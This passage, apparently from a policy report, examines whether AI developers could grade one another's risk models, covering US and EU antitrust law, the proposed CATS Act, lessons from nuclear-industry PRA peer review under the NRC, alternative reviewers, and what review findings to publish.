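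Congress could adapt this for AI. A hospital can satisfy the hearing requirement by appointing a panel whose members are not in direct economic competition with the doctor, though rivals can still investigate. For AI, specialists from other developers could draft the findings, while outsiders would hear the host's appeal. Hospitals must also report serious actions to a national database, and one that fails to do so can lose its immunity. Congress could similarly require AI developers to send adverse grades to a regulator.

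Immunity can also protect hostile reviewers. Courts generally ask whether the reviewers' conduct was objectively reasonable, so a doctor who sues may lose despite evidence that the reviewers were personally hostile. If Congress copied that test, a start-up might have no claim for damages against a reviewer who wanted it to fail but could point to a genuine defect. The start-up could still ask a court to stop the conduct, because the 1986 Act gives immunity only from damages.

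Without a new law, the developers can describe their plan to the Justice Department in writing before they carry it out and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. Private plaintiffs and the states can still sue. A reply can take months, although in March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days.

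Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that such procedures are too slow for urgent threats, and that the research act rarely helps because it calls for formal contracts. Those objections are weaker for peer review. Unlike a company that needs to warn its rivals about an attack it has just discovered, the organisers of a permanent review scheme can wait three months for permission. They would need a formal contract anyway.

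### The withdrawn guidelines and the CATS Act

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines for companies working with competitors, which dated from 2000, partly because they did not account for technologies such as AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should contain. The agencies appear not to have replaced the old guidelines by mid-November.

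The loss is smaller for AI developers than it might seem. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the agencies had promised not to challenge most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of the affected market. A scheme that included the leading developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies for safe harbours specifically for AI safety and cybersecurity.

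A bipartisan bill in Congress would go further. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, or CATS Act. According to Just Security, the bill covers six categories of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. It would let companies share information about these risks, help one another address them and coordinate delays, provided they notify the Justice Department before any delay.

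The bill would cover much of what peer reviewers do. A Google executive says it would let companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks (quoted in Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). But companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk, so a review that also served to reassure customers might not qualify. Boycotts would remain illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), so established companies could not use the law to jointly refuse to deal with a start-up.

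The bill's prospects are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of that bill, but neither article describes it as enacted.

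### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how Article 101 applies to competitors that work together. The Commission takes a stricter view of sharing plans than American courts do. An exchange about future prices, or about future product features that matter to consumers, can be a restriction by object, so the Commission need not prove any effect on the market. A single meeting may be enough to break the rules. The Commission also presumes that a company that receives such information and stays in the market uses it. A reviewer who hears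 a release plan and says nothing could therefore expose their employer to liability.

The Commission suggests that companies can confine sensitive information to a "clean team" of people who take no part in day-to-day commercial work and follow strict confidentiality rules, or hand it to an independent trustee. Either arrangement would suit peer review. Standard setting is generally safe if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and every company can use the standard on fair terms.

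An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. Fewer catastrophes would also benefit people who never use AI. In the sustainability chapter of its Guidelines, the Commission accepts benefits to society if the people who gain largely overlap with the consumers in the affected market. Developers could argue that the same reasoning applies to AI safety because AI users are a large share of the public, but the Guidelines have no chapter on AI safety.

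The European Commission has also punished companies for agreeing not to do better than the law required. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Some of the technical discussions at the carmakers' regular meetings were legitimate, but the companies had also agreed on details such as the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. AI companies would run a similar risk if they agreed that a category I grade was good enough and that none of them would aim for category II.

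### Real obstacle or convenient excuse

The legal question became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and acknowledged that some of this would need government help. He also wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

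Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, replied that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, made a similar argument, predicting that the cost of meeting new requirements would stifle newcomers.

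Other officials doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats.

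OpenAI agreed with the sceptics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The companies' conduct supports him, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information about threats.

The best evidence on the other side concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese companies. American developers lose money when others copy their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against it. If they still hold back, their lawyers' fear is probably genuine.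 The Just Security article is not neutral, since it comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, but this part of its case doesn't depend on trusting the companies' good intentions.

Fear of antitrust liability can be genuine and still exaggerated, and it can give a company a convenient reason not to open its files. Much of the dispute also concerns slowing development, which carries far more legal risk than grading a risk estimate. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about slowing development. Even for that, most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, and several suggested business review letters.

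No developer appears to have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter on reciprocal peer review. A request could describe a scheme that keeps prices and release dates out of the files, has no competitors on its appeal panel, and states in writing that each company decides for itself when to release. If the department objected, the companies would have strong evidence that antitrust law is an obstacle, but that excuse becomes harder to believe if they never ask.

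## Who relies on the grades, and how the nuclear reviews have held up

Even if the law allowed developers to grade one another, the grades would matter only if someone outside the companies used them to make decisions. In the nuclear industry, the NRC relies on peer reviews, which is the main reason utilities undergo them.

### What a utility gains

Under Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, issued in December 2020, a utility with an acceptable peer review can avoid an in-depth NRC review of its base model. The base model is the plant's general PRA, from which the utility derives the calculation for a particular request. According to the NRC, its reviewers can then concentrate on the concerns the peer reviewers raised and on assumptions that could change the decision. NRC staff expect category II to be good enough for most purposes.

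NRC staff told the agency's expert advisory committee that in the early 2000s it had considered having utilities submit their PRAs for a full staff review instead of using peer review (transcript published as NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2020). The industry supported the choice of peer review.

A good review helps a utility more when the decision depends heavily on the PRA. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020) ranks five uses of a PRA this way. Planning pipe inspections ranks lowest. The highest is a programme that lets a utility use its own PRA to calculate how long equipment may stay out of service, without asking the NRC each time. This programme gives a utility the most freedom, but it also involves the most complex initial review by the NRC.

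An AI regulator could similarly examine a developer's risk model closely once, then let the company use it to approve minor releases for a year. The regulator would want a much stronger peer review for that than for deciding how often to test a filter.

The NRC has been more cautious where it has less experience. In its original trial guide for advanced reactors, it committed only to helping reduce the need for an in-depth review.

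### What it must still disclose

Even after peer review, a utility applying to the NRC has to identify the requirements its risk model doesn't meet and the parts graded at a lower category than the application needs. It also reports what the peer reviewers thought of the model's key assumptions, and any changes to the plant that the model doesn't yet reflect.

For findings that affect the application, the utility describes how it changed the model and uses a sensitivity study to show that the problem doesn't undermine the decision. Suppose it wants to test a pump less often, and a finding about a shared power supply is still open. In its PRA, less testing adds 4 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage. With a very pessimistic assumption about the power supply, the increase is 7 in 10 million. The NRC generally treats an increase below 1 in a million as very small, so the finding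 probably wouldn't affect the decision. If the pessimistic figure were 3 in a million, the utility would have more trouble justifying the change.

NRC staff call this "dispositioning" a finding. It is weaker than closing one, which requires the NRC or an independent team to confirm the repair. A dispositioned finding can come up again with the next application, because an error that barely affects pump tests may matter a lot for fire protection. Gilbertson and colleagues report that staff agreed with industry commenters that utilities should decide whether to close findings by weighing the costs and benefits. For a newly developed method, however, the utility must close the findings or ask the NRC to judge the method.

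Utilities keep the full peer review results on file, with the reasons why each requirement is met, and the NRC can audit these records. Its staff can also send the utility written questions, watch an independent team as it closes findings, or audit that team's report. A utility therefore has to assume that someone may later compare its summary of a finding with the original.

### Complaints from NRC staff

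NRC staff comments on the 2018 draft of NEI 17-07 suggest that actual reviews often fell short of the procedure. In the copy that Anderson returned to the agency, the staff praised NEI's description of the host's self-assessment, which gives a reason and references for each grade, but wrote that the few self-assessments had "simply given the licensee's grade for itself". They wrote "This reads fine – but is not done" beside a later passage on how reviewers use the document.

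The complaint is serious because reviewers who lack those references lose time on site and may be more likely to accept the host's own grade. The staff also asked what to do if a utility claimed to have followed NEI 17-07 but its self-assessment looked nothing like the one described there.

NEI had described recommendations for improvement and recognition of a model's strengths as the major benefit of the reviews, ahead of the detailed grading. NRC staff replied that they had never seen this in a licence application or a peer review report. They also saw no reasonable way to update an old review when the standard changed. Apart from one well-defined procedure for reviews from before 2005, utilities assessed the differences themselves.

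This reflects poorly on a mature system, as do the staff's complaints that nobody collected inconsistencies between reviews and that consistency was still only "anticipated" after almost 20 years. But these comments came from people who wanted changes to a draft, and they included no figures. NRC staff also see mainly what utilities send them, so some useful recommendations may have stayed in the host's files.

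NEI responded largely by revising the text. It dropped the claim about anticipated consistency and presented the detailed grading as a major benefit alongside the recommendations. At the 2020 meeting, an NRC official recalled that the staff and the industry had resolved all of the staff's initial comments on the procedure, about 72 in total, over roughly two years. The agency then endorsed Revision 2 without exceptions. The NRC was satisfied with the written procedure, but its endorsement isn't evidence that hosts now write better self-assessments. No public count of such improvements appears to exist.

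### When reviewers had nothing to grade against

The reviews failed most clearly on fire models. About half of the utilities chose a risk-based alternative to the usual fire protection rules, which meant building probabilistic risk assessments for fire, often with new methods. The 2009 standard did not define what counted as a new method or set requirements for judging one.

Peer reviewers therefore had no agreed test, and the NRC could not rely on their verdicts. Its staff had to use written questions, audits and repeated calls instead, which burdened both sides. Gilbertson and colleagues call this a "loss of confidence" in peer review of new methods. For the programme that gives utilities the most freedom, the NRC added a licence condition requiring prior approval of any method it had not already accepted.

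The PWR Owners Group eventually supplied 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements for new methods, which the NRC endorsed in Revision 3. AI developers would start without such requirements for nearly all their methods, whereas the nuclear industry had lacked them mainly for fire methods. Peer review would probably not save a regulator work in the first year.

Members of the advisory committee had other doubts about the revised guide. Dennis Bley, a risk assessment specialist, said its section on key assumptions and uncertainty didn't have "much meat". The staff explained that every PRA has a long list of assumptions, and that they and the utilities had struggled to decide which were key. A developer's risk report could cause the same trouble if it listed 80 assumptions without showing which three determine the result.

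Bley was more troubled by a list of hazards at the end of the guide. The staff had removed some entries from the draft, including the danger of dropping a heavy load, to keep the list consistent with the 2009 standard. Bley argued that shortening the list made analysts and reviewers more likely to miss something important. Another member, Jose March-Leuba, pointed out that a PRA with missing hazards gives only a lower bound on the risk. The staff replied that the corresponding list in the standard wasn't mandatory, but promised to seriously consider the objection.

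Vesna Dimitrijevic asked what happens when a utility improves its model after the NRC has approved a decision based on the old one. The staff answered that the utility doesn't need a prompt peer review and can keep using the old model until the new one has passed. However, its licence conditions require it to make sure the settings it chose with the PRA remain acceptable. An AI regulator would need a similar requirement. Without one, a developer could discover that its old risk estimate was ten times too low and keep selling the product while it waited for reviewers.

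### Outside critics and operating experience

The best-known outside criticism, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2000), predates the current system. Lochbaum wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit often critical of the nuclear industry. He argued that utilities' risk studies unrealistically assumed that plants met every safety requirement, had no design flaws and did not age. He also found that studies of very similar plants gave very different results, and complained that the NRC had set no minimum standard for the studies.

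The industry has addressed some of this. ASME published its standard two years later, and peer reviewers now have to check that the model represents the plant as its owner built and operates it, which walk-throughs help them do. Differences between similar plants are harder to rule out because nobody is responsible for comparing the reviews.

A direct test would compare peer-reviewed models with independent ones. The NRC has its own risk model for each operating plant, which it uses to judge how serious an inspection finding is. If its results were closer to those of the utilities' PRAs with better grades, that would be useful evidence, but no published study appears to have made this comparison. Even close agreement would be only moderately reassuring, because NRC analysts use much of the same data and learn from the utilities' models.

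Accident records can't settle the question either. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since the standard appeared in 2002. About 100 reactors running for 24 years make about 2,400 reactor-years. If the true frequency of core damage were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 9 percent. At 1 in 10,000 the chance would be 79 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 98 percent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high accident rate, but it can't show whether a PRA that reports 1 in 100,000 is ten times too optimistic.

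Smaller events are more informative because they happen often enough to count. The industry has long complained that fire PRAs built with accepted methods predict more damage than plants experience. If so, peer reviewers may have given good grades to models that shared a pessimistic error. Reviewers compare a model with accepted practice, so they are unlikely to notice when the practice is wrong. An organiser of AI reviews could check for shared errors by asking hosts to predict how many attacks will get past a filter in the next six months, then comparing the predictions with the actual number.

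### A regulator with fewer people

NRC guidance still named Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 in November 2025, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026. The agency itself is changing quickly. An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors (POWER, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). In September 2026, the agency proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026).

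The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high attrition and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The article is mainly about a new rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from federal reactor demonstrations. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule, and critics feared it would weaken independent oversight. The agency replied that it would still do independent reviews.

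The advisory committee that questioned Revision 3 may also have less to do. In November 2026, the NRC issued a rule that limits the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The Commission can still request a particular review. The committee's chairman supported the change.

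None of this changes the peer review procedure, but a regulator with fewer experienced staff has more reason to rely on the industry's grades and is less able to notice bad ones. The staff who wrote the 2018 comments knew what was missing because they had read many applications. A new AI regulator would at first have no staff with that experience.

### Who could use the grades in AI

No AI regulator in the United States can deny a licence to a frontier model the way the NRC can to a reactor. But several laws and agreements create demand for outside review, and a grade from rival developers would count differently under each.

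Illinois SB 315 comes closest to creating a regular user of the reviews, because it calls for annual independent audits from 2028. A review run and signed by rivals would probably not be independent enough to qualify, but an auditor could still use the rivals' findings as evidence after checking a sample of them. If a good peer review made the audit shorter, developers would have some of the incentive that utilities have to do well.

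California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and describe how they use third parties to assess it. It does not require an audit, but a developer could presumably report a peer grade, since a rival is a third party. More usefully, the law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a company wrote annual peer review into its framework, the state could enforce that otherwise voluntary promise, at least until the company changed the framework and published its reasons.

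Two other Californian bills concern the reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would have considered an applicant's independence from the AI industry, so a body run by developers would have been a weak candidate, though it could have supplied evidence to a more independent certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules of conduct and a way to report misconduct. Peer reviewers might have had to register, but the bill would not have given their grades any special weight.

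The closest equivalent to the NRC is in the European Union. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. A peer grade for the risk estimate would not satisfy that commitment, because it requires tests of the model itself.

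The Commission can appoint outside experts for its own evaluations, but the AI Act requires them to be independent of every provider of AI models, so a rival's employee couldn't serve. The AI Office could still read a peer report that a developer submitted and look most closely at the parts the reviewers had marked down, much as NRC staff do. The grades would give developers a reason to cooperate only once the office announced that it intended to use them this way.

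The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for outside scrutiny. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which companies have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A peer review would fit most naturally among the internal controls. The board committee might learn more from a rival's engineer than from the company's own managers. But neither the committee nor the auditor would have to act on the grade, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

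Insurers can consider any evidence they choose. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, which makes the expected loss $1 million a year. If a peer review persuades the insurer that the chance is only 1 in 2,000, the developer could save up to $500,000 on its annual premium, which might pay for the review. The insurer would have to read the risk estimate as well as the grade, because a sound model can produce a high estimate. Since January 2026, optional standard wording has also let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and a good grade can't lower a developer's premium if no insurer will cover the risk.

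Of these users, only the AI Office could currently offer something like the NRC's arrangement, in which the regulator reviews a company's model less deeply if the company has opened it to peers. Illinois could come close if it allowed auditors to rely on peer findings. Without such an arrangement, a developer might go through peer review and still face all the same audits.

### Other people who could do the reviewing

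Developers also have alternatives to review by their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Accounting firms and consultancies sell audits, and government institutes test frontier models.

| Reviewers | Expertise | Independence | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers' staff | Current knowledge of training and safeguards | Weakest, since their employers gain or lose from the result | Hosts have most to fear from showing them training methods | About 16 full-time people for six developers, from a scarce pool |
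| Paid auditors | Good at checking records and controls, less so at frontier AI | Better, though a host that pays can switch to someone else | Set by contract | Fees, perhaps with little use of frontier specialists |
| Embedded evaluators | Good at testing, and they learn how the company works | They train no frontier models, but need the host's cooperation | Deepest so far | 36 full-time people, if six worked at each of six developers |
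| Government reviewers | Best knowledge of attackers, but companies pay specialists more | No commercial interest, but open to political pressure | Voluntary in some countries, compulsory in others | Taxpayers, or fees on developers |

Embedded evaluators look like the strongest single choice for reviewing a risk model. They can follow a risk estimate as it changes and ask an engineer about it the same day, while a visiting team sees one version for a few weeks. But they could grow too close to the people they work beside. The NRC has long had this problem with resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, and it normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators might need to move after one or two years, since they depend more on the company's goodwill.

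Rivals still know things that evaluators and auditors may not. An evaluator who has seen one company's filters can judge whether the tests were fair, but an engineer who built a rival's filters may know which attack the tests missed. Auditors are more useful for checking things like whether the filters ran on every route into the model last month. A scheme that used only one of these groups would leave some questions to people badly placed to answer them.

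### A team with a minority of developers

A mixed team could have seven members: a third-party evaluator as leader, a second evaluator already embedded at the host, an auditor, a risk analyst from another industry, a government specialist in the relevant threat, and two engineers from different rival developers.

The embedded evaluator would handle the host's most secret evidence. The two engineers would draft findings about the safeguards, and the auditor would check that those safeguards were operating. All seven would discuss the evidence, but only the five who don't work for a developer would vote on the grades. If an engineer disagreed with the result, the report would include the dissent and the host's reply.

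This would make much smaller demands on developers. In the earlier base case of 24 reviews a year, with five weeks for each reviewer, two engineers per team would need

24 × 2 × 5 = 240 person-weeks

or about five full-time people instead of 16. The five outsiders would need 600 person-weeks, which is more than 13 full-time people, and the few organisations that could supply them are already busy. With one full mixed review of each developer a year, the outsiders' share would fall to 150 person-weeks, or just over three full-time people. That seems a more realistic way to begin, with smaller teams to review changes in between.

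The independent majority might still defer to the engineers on technical points. To limit this, the leader could ask the engineers to explain each finding well enough for the risk analyst to trace its effect on the estimate. For example, an engineer who claimed that a filter was weak would have to show which attacks got through and how that changed the estimate. The leader could also get a written opinion from a specialist at a third developer when a grade depended on one person's judgement.

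To satisfy a law that requires an independent audit, an audit organisation could sign the report and take responsibility for it. Financial auditors do something similar when they consult an actuary about a pension fund. Regulators would have to decide whether such a specialist can work for a competitor, so the organisers should ask them before the first review.

### What to publish

The full report of a nuclear review normally stays with the utility. When the utility applies to the NRC, its application usually becomes public, along with its account of the relevant findings. An outsider can therefore read how the utility explained away a defect but can't check how the reviewers described it.

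AI developers would have to publish more, because no regulator reads the full reports on the public's behalf. A useful public report would give the grade for each requirement, the exact wording of the findings, the host's response, any dissent, and a list of the evidence the review team could not see. When the host fixed a defect, the organiser would mark the finding closed but keep the original text.

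Some details would have to wait until the problem was repaired. If reviewers found a way past a bioweapon filter, publishing it at once would help attackers. The report could still state immediately that there was a serious finding and which requirement it concerned. A deadline for publishing the details, perhaps 90 days, would make the host less likely to delay the repair just to keep them secret. If the details were still dangerous by then, the team leader could extend the deadline and publish the reason.

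A single overall score would be a mistake, because readers would take it for a measure of how safe the company's products are. Each report should give the estimate beside the grades, with its range of uncertainty and a clear statement of the harm it covers.

The organiser could also publish a yearly comparison of how different teams graded the same requirement. If one team accepted a survey of 16 employees as evidence and another rejected a survey of 40, readers would see the inconsistency, and the people who wrote the standard could decide which team was right. In 2018, after almost 20 years of nuclear reviews, NRC staff noted that the procedures still had no way to collect such differences. An AI scheme could more easily include one from the start, when there would be only six developers to compare.
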